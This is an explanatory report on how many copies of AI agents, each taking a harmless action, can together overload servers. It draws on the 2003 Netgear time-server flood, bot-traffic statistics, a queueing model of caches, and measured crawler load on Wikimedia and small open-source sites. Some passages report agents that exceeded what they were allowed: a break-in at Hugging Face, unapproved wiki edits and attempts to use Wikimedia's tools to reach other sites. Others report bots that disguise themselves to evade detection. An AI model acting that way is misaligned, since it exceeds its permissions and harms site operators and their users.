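# Harms when many copies of an AI agent repeat the same harmless action

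## Agents, copies and harms that show only in the total

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method, so it can book a table as well as recommend a restaurant. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public agent tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by what they let an agent do. Over that period, tools that change something outside the model, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't measure how often agents called each tool, and 90% of the downloads were for software work. The shift from reading to acting is therefore clearest among programmers' agents and less certain for agents that do other work, such as booking tables.

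Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. A copy is one running instance of an agent, working on one task and normally unaware of the others. If fifty thousand people ask the same assistant about the same concert on the same evening, fifty thousand copies start work, each with no information about the rest. The operator is the company or person who runs the copies and can set rules for all of them, and a fleet is all the copies that one operator has running. A target is the server, stock of goods or person that the copies' actions affect.

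A careful operator may have the agent predict the consequences of an action, such as submitting a form or sending a message, before taking it. The agent goes ahead only if the predicted result fits the user's wishes and the operator's rules. This is meant to catch a payment to the wrong account, or the deletion of a file that somebody still needs.

Suppose an agent correctly predicts that opening a page on a small museum's website will take the server a fraction of a second and bother nobody. Ten thousand copies make the same correct prediction and open the page within the same minute, and the site goes down. Each copy was right about its own action, which the museum would not have minded from a single visitor.

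A target has a capacity *C*, the number of requests it can handle in a given time before its service gets worse or stops. One copy sends *r* requests in that time, and because *r* is far below *C*, its forecast of "no harm" is true. *N* copies send *N* × *r* requests. Once that total passes *C*, the target is harmed, although each copy's forecast was accurate for its own action. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors which are tolerable in isolation can compound among many agents, and that developers still test their systems one at a time. The museum's case is narrower and in a way worse, because no copy has to make an error. The unauthorized intrusions by agents in 2026, such as the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) mentions, are a different problem, because each act was wrong in itself.

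Four conditions together produce it:

1. Many copies are running.
2. Their actions fall on one shared target.
3. The target's capacity is small compared with what the copies can demand of it.
4. The copies make similar choices.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the harm usually doesn't occur. Ten thousand copies that each open a different site don't cause problems for any of those sites, and ten thousand extra visits to a large search engine are negligible next to its ordinary traffic. Conditions 2 and 4 overlap, since copies usually end up at the same target by making similar choices, but a target can also be so popular that very different visitors choose it.

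Agents differ from a crowd of people most in how similarly they act. Ten thousand people looking for a dentist will start from different directories at different hours, and many will give up halfway. Stein argues that agents' actions are often more correlated than those of the people they replace, meaning that agents make the same choice or mistake in the same situation, because their training is similar and many run on the same underlying model. Stein takes this claim from earlier work and does not measure it.

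Some of these harms depend only on the total number of actions. A clinic with forty free appointments runs out after forty bookings, whether they arrive in a minute or over a week. Other harms occur only when the copies act at about the same time. A server that can handle fifty requests a second can easily handle 100,000 visits spread over a day, just over one a second, but fails if they all arrive within a minute. If spreading out the same actions would remove the harm, a random delay for each copy, which engineers call jitter, would prevent it. Otherwise, only fewer actions will help.

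Some of the harms in Stein's survey depend on timing, such as agents flooding government websites or emergency phone lines built for people, or financial agents causing a bank run by all withdrawing money at once. Stein judged such large-scale harms "mostly theoretical" so far. Much of the firmest evidence for the mechanism comes from machines far simpler than AI agents.

### The Wisconsin time server, 2003

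Computers and home routers set their clocks by sending a short query over the internet to a time server, which sends back the current time. The University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a free public time server. At about 8:00 a.m. on 14 May 2003, traffic into the campus began climbing far above its usual peak of about 40,000 packets (small parcels of data) a second. By 9:40 it was causing trouble for the university's measurement systems and some of its older routers. The University of Wisconsin (2003) published an account of what followed.

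By eleven o'clock the network staff had traced the surge to queries for the time server, and they thought it was a deliberate attack. Unusually, all the queries had the same source port, 23457, a number the sending program attaches to its packets. The staff used it to block those packets at the border of WiscNet, the university's internet provider, while still serving everyone else. They expected the flood to subside within hours.

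A month later the traffic was still arriving, at over 250,000 packets a second and rising. (*The Rising Tide*, a paper on devices that flood servers through bad design, puts the rate above 280,000.) David Plonka, who investigated for the university, let a small number of the packets through. They were well-formed requests for the time from real addresses, many of them repeating about once a second, and he found nothing malicious in them. He wrote to two other universities where some of the packets came from, and staff at both found that the sender was a home router made by Netgear. Plonka then downloaded Netgear's firmware, the software built into the router, and found that it contained both the number 23457 and the address of Wisconsin's server.

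The firmware sent a query to that one address every second until it received a reply, then waited between a minute and a day, depending on the model, before querying again. At its fastest, a router sent 76 bytes a second, too little for anyone running a server to notice. But Netgear reported that it had made 707,147 of the affected devices, and the university calculated that about 700,000 of them could together send 700,000 packets, or 426 megabits, every second. The filter that protected the campus in May must have made this worse, because routers whose queries it blocked never received a reply and so kept querying every second.

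Sending one query a second is bad engineering, and Plonka calls it ridiculous, so the single action was not quite blameless. Still, the flaw did damage only when many routers repeated it, and a reviewer who tested one router would have seen its clock working correctly.

Fixing the problem took longer than diagnosing it. Plonka wrote to Netgear on 16 June, heard nothing, telephoned two executives, and got a reply from its director of support on 19 June. Netgear produced corrected firmware in July. Both sides doubted that this would be enough, because few owners knew that their router checked the time, let alone that it needed an update. A recall looked impractical because the devices seemed to work and few buyers had registered them. The reviewers briefly considered sending the routers false times so that owners would notice something wrong, but dropped the idea.

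The university had two options left. It could serve all the queries, with pairs of time servers at three sites in Wisconsin sharing one address, or it could withdraw the address from the internet's routing tables so that the queries never left their home networks. Withdrawing it would have meant giving up as many as 4,096 of the university's own addresses for as long as the routers lasted. In August 2003 the university was still answering every query while it negotiated with Netgear. This worked fairly well because a router stopped flooding once it got a reply, though hundreds never received the replies and kept flooding. Light Blue Touchpaper's *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)* reports that Netgear gave the university $375,000 over three years soon after Plonka found the cause. The post gives the routers' retry interval as five seconds, but the university's figure of one second is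 more reliable because it is based on captured packets.

The routers could do harm with or without synchronized timing. While they lacked a reply, hundreds of thousands of them sent steady streams of queries that overlapped all day. After an outage, every router that had lost contact could also return at once and query every second. Plonka looked for that effect after the August 2003 blackout in the eastern United States and found only slightly less traffic while the power was out. Electricity came back area by area, so the routers restarted in stages, which spread out their queries as a deliberate delay would have.

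Trinity College Dublin had a flood similar to Wisconsin's in October 2002. Tardis, a shareware program that set the clock on Windows computers, overwhelmed a web server there with about 420 requests a second. *The Rising Tide* gives the program's polling rate as up to once a minute, and at that rate about 25,000 copies would produce this load. The administrators in Dublin did send back a false time, and the requests fell substantially. CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, had the same trouble with about 85,000 routers from another maker, SMC, but those retried only twice a minute, so they sent perhaps 2,800 packets a second. At Netgear's retry interval they would have sent thirty times as many. The total can also grow without a fault. Mills, Levine and colleagues reported in *Coping with Overload on the Network Time Protocol Public Servers* that the load on the US government's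 public time servers had doubled in two years and that the main ones were nearing capacity.

An operator whose agents run on its own servers can correct them more easily than Netgear could correct its routers, because one change on the servers reaches every copy at once. Agents that people install on their own computers are more like the routers, because a correction helps only where somebody installs it.

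### How much web traffic is automated

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects millions of websites, posted figures in which bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages and people 42.6%. Observer reports that he had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027.

Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Human* defines bot traffic as any traffic that does not come from people, which includes search engine indexers, tools that check whether a site is up, scrapers and attacks, as well as AI systems. Cloudflare estimates the split between bot and human traffic by scoring each request. Its *Bot classes* labels a score from 1 to 29 "likely automated" and one from 30 to 99 "likely human". IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes the company's Rynne Whitnah as saying that in a sense bots had outnumbered people online for a long time, in the form of scrapers and indexers,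 and that these probably make up much of the figure.

The 57% covers only requests for HTML, the text file at the core of a page. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare data reported in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). This share is lower, probably because a person's browser also requests the page's pictures, scripts and fonts, while many bots request only the HTML.

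Other firms report different numbers. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French security company, put bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 and found that they overtook people in 2023. Imperva, which Thales owns, counts traffic on the applications it defends, and login and checkout pages attract more automation than the average page. No company sees the whole web, and the industry has no standard measure. Detection also makes mistakes in both directions. Browsers controlled by agents can pass for people, and researchers at the University of Bamberg found that detection systems misfired on real traffic often enough to produce soft-block rates of 7% to 15%. In *Bots outnumber humans online* (Ma and Wong), Avani Wildani, formerly Cloudflare's head of AI research, says that telling the two apart is "a constant struggle" across the industry. On 24 September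 2026, Cloudflare's bot share rose by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, which seems right because visitors in three countries rarely change their habits on the same day.

Thales and HUMAN Security, which both publish statistics on bot traffic, also sell protection against bots. So does Cloudflare, which has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025 and offers sites a system for charging crawlers per page. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, has forecast that automated traffic could reach a thousand times human traffic within five years, and Cloudflare would collect some of the fees those crawlers pay. The rise in automated traffic is less doubtful, because firms with different customers and methods all report it.

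Agents that act for a person make up a small but uncertain share of web traffic. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* cites Cloudflare's finding that AI bots of every kind averaged 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. Most AI crawling still collects pages for training. Cloudflare labeled 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 as "user action", meaning that an agent requested a page to answer one person's question. Yet TechnologyChecker found that Anthropic's fetcher for such requests made 5.72% of all requests from verified bots in September. The two percentages have different bases, but they are hard to reconcile unless Cloudflare files some of that fetcher's traffic under another label.

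HUMAN Security reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, a figure that is so high mostly because there was little such traffic before. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives a steadier figure from Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare's. Requests from AI bots on Fastly's network grew by around 30% between January and May 2026, about 6.5 times as fast as human traffic. Part of the increase comes from fan-out, the number of requests that one task produces. Sandi Besen of IBM Research gave the example of a research agent that runs about twenty searches for a single question.

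## How harmless requests overload a server

Each search that an agent runs ends in requests for pages, and the load each request puts on the site depends mostly on whether it reaches the site's own server, called the origin. Most large sites and many small ones put a cache in front of the origin, which is a fast store of copies that answers requests in the origin's place. Companies such as Cloudflare run caches in many cities, known as a content delivery network (CDN), so the copies are also close to readers. A request that a stored copy can answer is a cache hit, and any other request is a cache miss, which the origin has to handle.

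### One request, from the agent to the database

Mouzeli (2026), who helps run Wikipedia's servers at the Wikimedia Foundation, traces a request's path through them in *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*. The request first reaches a caching server, where a program called HAProxy handles encryption and limits clients that send requests too quickly. Varnish then looks for the page in memory, which holds the most popular pages. If the page isn't there, Apache Traffic Server looks on disk. Over 90% of requests go no further than the caching server, which has to look up the page and send some bytes for each one.

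Requests that the caches can't answer go on to MediaWiki, the software that builds Wikipedia's pages. It runs code to assemble the page, taking the data from shared memory or memcached (a store of frequently used data) if it can, and otherwise from a database. The Wikimedia Foundation's 270 database servers answer about 600,000 queries a second. Its record of 800,000 page and file requests a second was about six times the usual traffic, so a normal day brings about 130,000 a second, of which at most 13,000 or so get past the caches. That is roughly 45 database queries for each request that gets past. The real figure is lower because some queries come from edits and background jobs, but these requests clearly take far more work than those the caches answer.

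An agent uses little of what a site sends. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, ran 100 queries through a common setup in which a search service returns five addresses and a program fetches the pages. In the median case, the model used 7.1 KB of text from 761 KB of HTML. Opening the same pages in a full browser transferred 5.75 MB. A median desktop page takes 70 to 77 requests to load completely, so an agent that drives a browser sends dozens of requests where a program that fetches only the HTML sends one. However, most of the extra requests are for images and scripts, which caches store well.

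A client that has kept an old copy of a page can also check whether the page has changed, and if it hasn't, the server replies with a few bytes. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran test sites and logged requests from the fetchers behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's APIs. None of the fetchers ever made this check, and when they returned to a page, they requested all of it again.

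### Why agents miss the cache more often

Caches work because people read the same things. *Running Wikipedia on bare metal* gives the rule of thumb that about 80% of traffic goes to 20% of the content. A papal announcement brought a record 800,000 requests a second, and Wikipedia stayed up, presumably in part because so many readers wanted the same few articles.

If ten thousand copies of an agent open the same cacheable page, the origin server has to build it only once, provided the cache holds back the duplicate requests until the first reply arrives. The small museum's site would probably have survived its ten thousand visitors behind such a cache. Identical requests for a well-cached page therefore put little load on the server, but the load grows when the requests differ in detail or when no cache can store the answer.

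*Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI traffic differs from human traffic. Avani Wildani, who co-wrote the paper, and Suleman Ahmad, a Cloudflare colleague, explain the work in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*. They describe an assistant that collects images, documentation and articles from dozens of unrelated sources for one answer. Many of these pages have few readers, so they are not already in the cache. On Wikipedia, bots now often request pages that used to get hardly any visits.

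Small differences between addresses also cause cache misses. Mouzeli (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black*, explains that a cache stores each page under its address, often together with the reader's language and type of compression. Two addresses that differ only in a search term count as two pages. If a thousand copies search a clinic's site for a dentist, each in slightly different words, the searches count as a thousand pages. A calendar of free appointments goes out of date with every booking, so sites often don't cache it.

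Copies also start without the files a returning visitor's browser has saved, such as the site's logo, style sheets and scripts. Instances of an AI crawler share no session, as Wildani and Ahmad point out, and each looks like a new visitor even if all of them want the same content. However, Chen and colleagues found that three of the four companies they tested answer one customer's question from a page fetched for another. This spares sites some load, but mostly on popular pages, which the site's own cache would usually have served anyway.

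Some agents search, read, and then search again with a better question. The Cloudflare and ETH Zurich researchers modeled this loop and found that typically 70% to 100% of the pages in each round were new. Answers became more accurate with more rounds, which gives operators a reason to allow more of them. The share of requests that miss the cache may be lower, because a page that is new to one agent may already be cached from someone else's request. Hua and Xiao did find repetition within tasks. When they ran a small search agent on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, 30.5% of its queries after the first repeated an earlier one word for word. Even with those repeats removed, 32% to 55% of the passages that a new query returned had already come up in the task. A cache that stores whole pages by address can't make much use of this overlap between passages.

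The last cause leads to cache misses for people who never dealt with an agent. A full cache has to remove a page before it can store a new one, and it usually removes the one that has gone longest without a request ("least recently used", or LRU). A page therefore stays cached until its next reader only if clients request fewer different pages in the meantime than the cache can hold. Suppose a cache holds 10,000 pages, and somebody opens a particular page every ten minutes. If other readers open 6,000 different pages in between, the page is still there. If copies of an agent also request ten rarely read pages a second, they add another 6,000, and the cache removes the page before its next reader comes. That reader's request then goes to the origin.

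A site owner can easily overlook this effect because a client may find most of its own pages in the cache while the pages it adds push out the ones shoppers want. *Beyond Bot Labels* (2026), a study of online shops' logs, therefore counts shoppers' cache misses after such evictions. In its sample, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual change in shoppers' hits.

### What Zhang and colleagues measured

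Zhang and colleagues built a prototype CDN modeled on Wikimedia's and concluded that even modest amounts of AI traffic make it markedly less efficient. Chen and colleagues report that when the experimenters sent controlled amounts of AI traffic to a Varnish cache, the miss rate doubled when AI made up 25% of requests and tripled at 100%.

If 100% means that every request came from AI, raising the AI share to 25% caused half of the total increase. It would have caused only a quarter if AI and other traffic had each kept a constant miss rate. Eviction would explain the difference, since AI requests would push out pages that the other 75% of requests needed. But AI requests may also find more of one another's pages in the cache when there are more of them, so the numbers are consistent with eviction but don't prove it.

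The effect is milder in live traffic. Wildani and Ahmad compared the hit rate of a single Cloudflare node with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify. The hit rate was clearly lower with the crawlers, but they call the impact "still relatively limited". Most traffic from AI bots with a single declared purpose is for collecting training data, which they consider harder on caches than search. The comparison therefore reflects the effect of bulk collection more than that of agents that fetch a page to answer one person's question.

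Zhang and colleagues propose that caches filter AI requests or send them to a separate tier, so that those requests don't displace the pages people read. Changing the rule for which pages a cache evicts might also help. Wildani and Ahmad's early experiments with two newer rules, SIEVE and S3-FIFO, suggest that people could get the same hit rate with or without AI traffic. Either remedy protects the cache, but requests for pages that no cache holds still reach the origin server.

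### The queue at the origin

Suppose a mid-sized site's origin server can handle 50 requests a second. People send the site 200 requests a second, and the cache answers 90% of them, leaving 20 for the origin. Then 10,000 copies of an agent each start doing one task an hour on the site, with 12 requests per task. Twelve is modest, since an audit that Chen and colleagues cite found that one question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. In the worst case, all twelve miss the cache, and the copies add 120,000 requests an hour, or 33.3 a second, to the origin's load. The total is then 53.3 requests a second, which is more than the origin can handle.

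The simplest queueing model has one server that works on one request at a time. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a second. The server can complete μ a second when it has enough to do, and service times vary at random, following an exponential distribution. Let *W* be the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion. By Little's law, a general result about queues, the mean number of requests at the server is then λ*W*. A new request finds that many ahead of it on average, waits for them, and then needs its own service, at 1/μ seconds each:

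*W* = (λ*W* + 1)/μ, and therefore *W* = 1/(μ − λ).

When only people use the server, *W* is 1/(50 − 20) seconds, or about 33 ms. The table covers cases with copies of the agent added, and its last column is derived below.

| Copies | Requests per second at the origin | Mean time per request | Waiting that one more request causes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33 ms | 0.02 s |
| 5,000 | 36.7 | 75 ms | 0.2 s |
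| 8,000 | 46.7 | 300 ms | 4.2 s |
| 8,500 | 48.3 | 600 ms | 17 s |
| 9,000 | 50 | no steady state | no limit |
| 10,000 | 53.3 | backlog grows by 3.3 requests a second | no limit |

At 9,000 copies, requests arrive exactly as fast as the server can complete them, so it never catches up after a busy moment and the queue has no stable length. At 10,000 copies, 12,000 requests are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes four minutes to complete.

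A single copy raises the mean time by about 0.0037 ms, too little to measure. An operator who multiplied that by ten thousand copies would expect an increase of about 37 ms, to a mean of 70 ms, which is a little slower than before and no cause for concern. That estimate is wrong because each copy's effect depends on how many others are already there.

The model also gives the delay that one request causes for everybody else. Each second, all requests together spend λ*W* = λ/(μ − λ) seconds at the server. An extra request raises that total by its derivative with respect to λ, which is μ/(μ − λ)². Part of this is the time that the extra request itself spends there, 1/(μ − λ). The rest falls on others:

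μ/(μ − λ)² − 1/(μ − λ) = λ/(μ − λ)².

When only people are using the site, one request adds a total of 0.02 seconds to other visitors' waiting. When 8,000 copies are also running, it adds 4.2 seconds, about as much as delaying 210 later requests by 20 ms each. The request and the work the server does for it are the same in both cases. The copy that sent it sees the page load in 300 ms, an ordinary time for a web page. But the 12 requests in its task add about 50 seconds to other visitors' waiting, a little over 40% of it for people and the rest for other copies.

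Caching can greatly increase the number of copies a site can handle. If the copies missed the cache as rarely as people do, all 10,000 would add only 3.3 requests a second to the origin's load, and the mean response time would rise from 33 to 38 ms. If 70% of their requests missed, the mean would rise to 150 ms. But the copies' requests for rare pages can also evict pages that people want. If this lowered people's hit rate from 90% to 85%, people's requests to the origin would rise from 20 to 30 a second. If all the copies' requests missed the cache, the site would then reach its limit at 6,000 copies instead of 9,000.

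All of this assumes that the copies spread their tasks over the hour. If 8,000 copies sent their requests together on the hour, 96,000 would arrive at once, and the server, which has spare capacity for 30 a second, would need 53 minutes to clear them. Spreading the requests with random delays (jitter) would bring the mean time back to 300 ms. With 10,000 copies, jitter would not help for long, because requests would arrive faster than the server could clear them.

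### Retries

Once a server starts returning errors, clients retry, which adds to the load. Suppose the site with 10,000 copies refuses the requests it can't handle instead of queueing them, and every client, including people's browsers, tries a failed request up to three more times. If a share *p* of attempts fails, a request takes 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ attempts on average. Without retries, the site would refuse 3.3 of its 53.3 requests a second, or about 6%. With retries, the extra load raises *p*, which causes more retries, until the load settles at 100 attempts a second and half of them fail.

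The retries have doubled the traffic, but the site still completes only 50 requests a second, so about 6% of requests still fail in the end. Yet if one client stopped retrying while the others continued, half of its requests would fail, so each client has a good reason to keep retrying.

That calculation assumes that refusing a request takes no work. If refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of serving one, the load settles at about 135 attempts a second. The site then completes only 40 requests a second, and 24% of requests fail for good, compared with 7% if nobody retried.

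Timeouts are worse than refusals because a client that gives up after a few seconds and tries again may leave its first request in the queue, and the server later processes that request even though the client has stopped waiting for it. This can keep a site down after the copies that started the overload have left. In the example, people alone make 20 requests a second at the origin, well within its capacity. If each request times out and the client tries four times, the origin gets 80 a second, and the queue stays too long for any answer to arrive in time. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and to end it they usually have to turn clients away or empty the queue.

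Retries at different levels multiply. If the fetching program tries a failing page four times per call, and the agent calls the program three times before giving up, one question produces twelve requests. The Netgear routers that flooded the University of Wisconsin's server were an extreme case because they retried without limit.

Current fetchers respond differently to server errors. When Chen and colleagues returned an error, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests per question and Anthropic's sent one. xAI's sent five to seven in parallel, about as many as it sends when there is no error. The researchers also attached a header asking clients to wait ten seconds before trying again, but no service waited and then retried. After an error, however, OpenAI sent no new request for that page for about 25 minutes, and Anthropic sent none in a test that ran for up to 11 hours. This should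 reduce retries when many copies request the same broken page, but it does not help when they request different pages from the same struggling server.

### Where the model departs from real servers

A real server usually handles many requests in parallel. If ten workers share the same total capacity, each request takes longer when traffic is light, but queues form at a higher load and then lengthen more abruptly. The mean time is therefore a weaker early sign of overload than it is in the table. The limit is still 50 requests a second.

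Processing times also vary more than the model assumes. A search of the whole catalog can take a hundred times as long as a plain page, and a few such searches delay every request behind them. Agents that search more and browse less than people do would lower the service rate μ as well as raise the arrival rate λ. Arrivals aren't independent either. Wildani and Ahmad note that AI bots often send many requests in parallel, and bursts make queues longer than random arrivals at the same average rate. The model therefore probably underestimates the delays agents cause.

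Other differences weaken this result. Queues have a maximum length, and people leave slow sites, which reduces the load, though the site loses those visitors. The server may run short of something other than processing time, such as database connections or bandwidth, in which case the limit depends on which pages the copies open. A site that rents its servers can often add more as traffic rises, so it stays up but the copies' combined requests raise its hosting bill. Mouzeli's account of what bots cost Wikimedia includes traffic, computing, electricity and the working time of the engineers who watch for the next surge.

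## Measured load on open-source projects and small websites

Wikimedia's engineers found that bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, meaning requests that miss the regional caches and go on to the main data centers (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). If both shares describe the same traffic, a bot's pageview was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to reach the main data centers. The engineers noticed the imbalance during a system migration, when they saw that only a fraction of the clients behind the resource-intensive requests ran JavaScript, the code a browser executes to display a page. An agent that drives a real browser also runs JavaScript and would have been counted as a person, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum.

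Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, video and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. Mueller and colleagues attribute this largely to programs that copy Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free media files, to supply AI models with images.

The extra load mattered when people needed the same connections. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many readers also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. For about an hour, a few of its internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users, until engineers rerouted the traffic.

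Mueller and colleagues say that such a surge should have caused no trouble, and they blame the higher baseline. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it contributed. If normal traffic at the time was *b*, the video added another *b*. Without the growth since January 2024, the baseline would have been at least about two thirds of *b*, assuming that other traffic grew no faster than media did. The peak would then have been at least about 1.67*b* instead of 2*b*. The growth in bot traffic therefore made up at most a sixth of the peak, while the extra viewing made up half. An extra sixth can still be enough to fill a connection, but the bots only used up spare capacity that Wikimedia keeps for such surges.

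Some people who copy Commons in bulk have no way to do it that puts less load on the servers. In a discussion under the post, a Wikipedia editor who writes as HaeB objected that Wikimedia had offered no downloadable archive of Commons files for over a decade. In its robot policy at the time, Wikimedia asked clients to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, a speed at which a petabyte takes about ten years. The notes of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025) include a remark from a Wikimedia Finland participant who had copied all of Commons once for a research calculation. The participant expected the next copy to be another petabyte and take another three months, which would require about forty times the permitted speed.

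Mueller replied to HaeB that an archive would help researchers but probably wouldn't change what companies do. Crawlers take text that Wikimedia already offers as an archive, because their owners prefer one tool that works on every site.

### Who the bots are

heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* points out that the Foundation did not say who ran the bots. Part of the reason is that a client chooses the name it sends, and anyone can claim to be a well-known crawler. Other bots claim to be people. Around May 2025, Wikimedia saw unusually heavy traffic that looked human, most of it from Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic-language update on Wikipedia's traffic, says that the staff then improved their detection and reclassified the data for March to August. Much of the excess in May and June turned out to come from bots built to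 escape detection. The 35% figure dates from before this correction, so bots' true share of pageviews may have been higher.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, for breaking its policies. The Foundation expects this share to rise as detection improves. The rest came from clients that followed the rules or that Wikimedia had not caught.

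In October 2026 the Foundation did name a company, OpenAI, in a statement summarized by InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Agents that the Foundation links to OpenAI made millions of requests to Wikimedia's public programming interfaces and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Commons and on Wikidata, a database of facts. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search that database. The Foundation suspects that this helped cause a partial outage of the service in May.

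This incident comes closest of any on record to agents taking down a public service with ordinary queries, but the evidence is thin. Even 500,000 queries, spread evenly over a month, come to about one every five seconds. They could have hurt the service only if they arrived in bursts or were hard to compute, and Wikimedia calls them only a possible factor. Some of the same agents also edited wikis without approval and tried to use Wikimedia's tools to reach other sites, which would be wrong even if only one agent did it. Others left notes about their tasks in a public notepad, but the Foundation found no sign that agents used the notes to coordinate.

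### Outages at smaller projects

SourceHut, a service where programmers store and share code, has a tiny staff compared with Wikimedia, which has about 40 engineers who keep its sites running. SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (March 2025) that he had been spending 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week dealing with AI crawlers, and that the site was having dozens of brief outages a week. The crawlers requested pages that take a lot of computation to generate, such as every commit (a saved change to the code) in every project, and the "blame" view, which traces each line of a file to the change that introduced it.

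DeVault had trouble stopping the requests because, according to his logs, they came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home internet connections, and carried the names of ordinary browsers. No address sent more than one request in any period he tried to measure, and each request on its own was one any programmer might make. He was sure AI companies were responsible, but nobody can identify a company from logs like these.

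Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages in May 2024, almost 10 of them in one day. The bandwidth cost over $5,000. A bug made the crawler download the same files over and over, and it never checked whether a file had changed. Read the Docs blocked it and asked the company behind it for its money back. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers in general, traffic for its downloadable files fell by about 75%, from 800 to 200 gigabytes a day.

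Niccolò Venerandi's *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025) describes similar trouble at several other open-source projects in early 2025. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, began requiring each visitor's browser to complete a short calculation before opening its code-hosting site. In two and a half hours, about 81,000 requests arrived and only 3% passed. Nine requests a second would be a negligible load for cached pages, but a code-hosting site generates many of its pages on request. Failing the test is good evidence that a client was a program, but it doesn't show whether the program was collecting training data.

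A crawler overloaded the code-hosting site of KDE, another desktop project, and for a time KDE's own developers couldn't reach it. The requests came from addresses belonging to Alibaba, which rents servers to other companies, so the crawler could belong to Alibaba or any of its customers. Kevin Fenzi, who helps run the servers of the Linux distribution Fedora, ended up blocking all of Brazil from one of its sites, including any Brazilian programmers who wanted to use it. The Linux news site LWN.net said in January 2025 that scrapers were in effect mounting a denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests that makes a site unavailable. Heise reports that LWN.net had become slower for all its readers.

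The attribution is firmer for Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of human bodies. Its website shows over 65,000 products, each with at least three photographs. Julie Bort reported in TechCrunch's *How OpenAI's bot crushed this seven-person company's website* (2025) that OpenAI's crawler sent tens of thousands of requests from about 600 addresses to download all of it. The site went down during American business hours, and the owner expected a higher bill from his hosting company. The company hadn't set up a proper robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may read, so by the web's usual conventions the crawler was free to collect the pages, but not so fast that the site went down.

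Libraries, museums and similar institutions report the same thing in less detail. Michael Weinberg surveyed 43 of them for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025). Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots collecting training data. The institutions judged the cause themselves, and those with a traffic problem were probably more willing to respond. Many didn't notice the growth until it took their collections offline, as the queueing model predicts.

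### What one question sends to a site

A site's log shows requests but not the questions that prompted them. Chen and colleagues, whose tests of error handling were discussed earlier, asked the questions themselves and recorded the resulting requests.

The researchers set up two small websites, one behind Cloudflare with its cache switched off and one that clients reached directly. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they used the companies' APIs to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each question named one page on the sites and asked for codes hidden in it, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. Each page's address contained a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could match a request to its sender even if it carried a false name. They normally ran each test at least three times. They also typed questions into ten consumer apps, and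 they left Google's API out of most of the tests because its page reader failed too often on their sites.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per question about one page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | an ordinary browser |
| Asks for robots.txt | no | yes | no request found |
| Requests after "page not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
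| Requests after "unavailable, wait ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |
| Age that a stored copy can reach | about 30 minutes | a day or more | a day or more |

When a page is working, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers request it once, under their own names, from one or two cloud companies' networks. xAI's fetcher makes six requests that overlap in time, so most of them cannot be retries. It also downloads large pages in full but uses only the first 0.5 MB, so for a 2 MB page the site sends 12 MB across the six requests.

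xAI used 7,774 addresses for 8,286 requests, spread over about 1,260 networks. The researchers looked up a random 100 of these requests by hand and found that 62 came from internet and telephone companies, about half of them in South America. This does not connect xAI to the disguised traffic that Wikimedia saw from Brazil, or to SourceHut's. It does show that a commercial service can produce logs like SourceHut's while it answers customers' questions.

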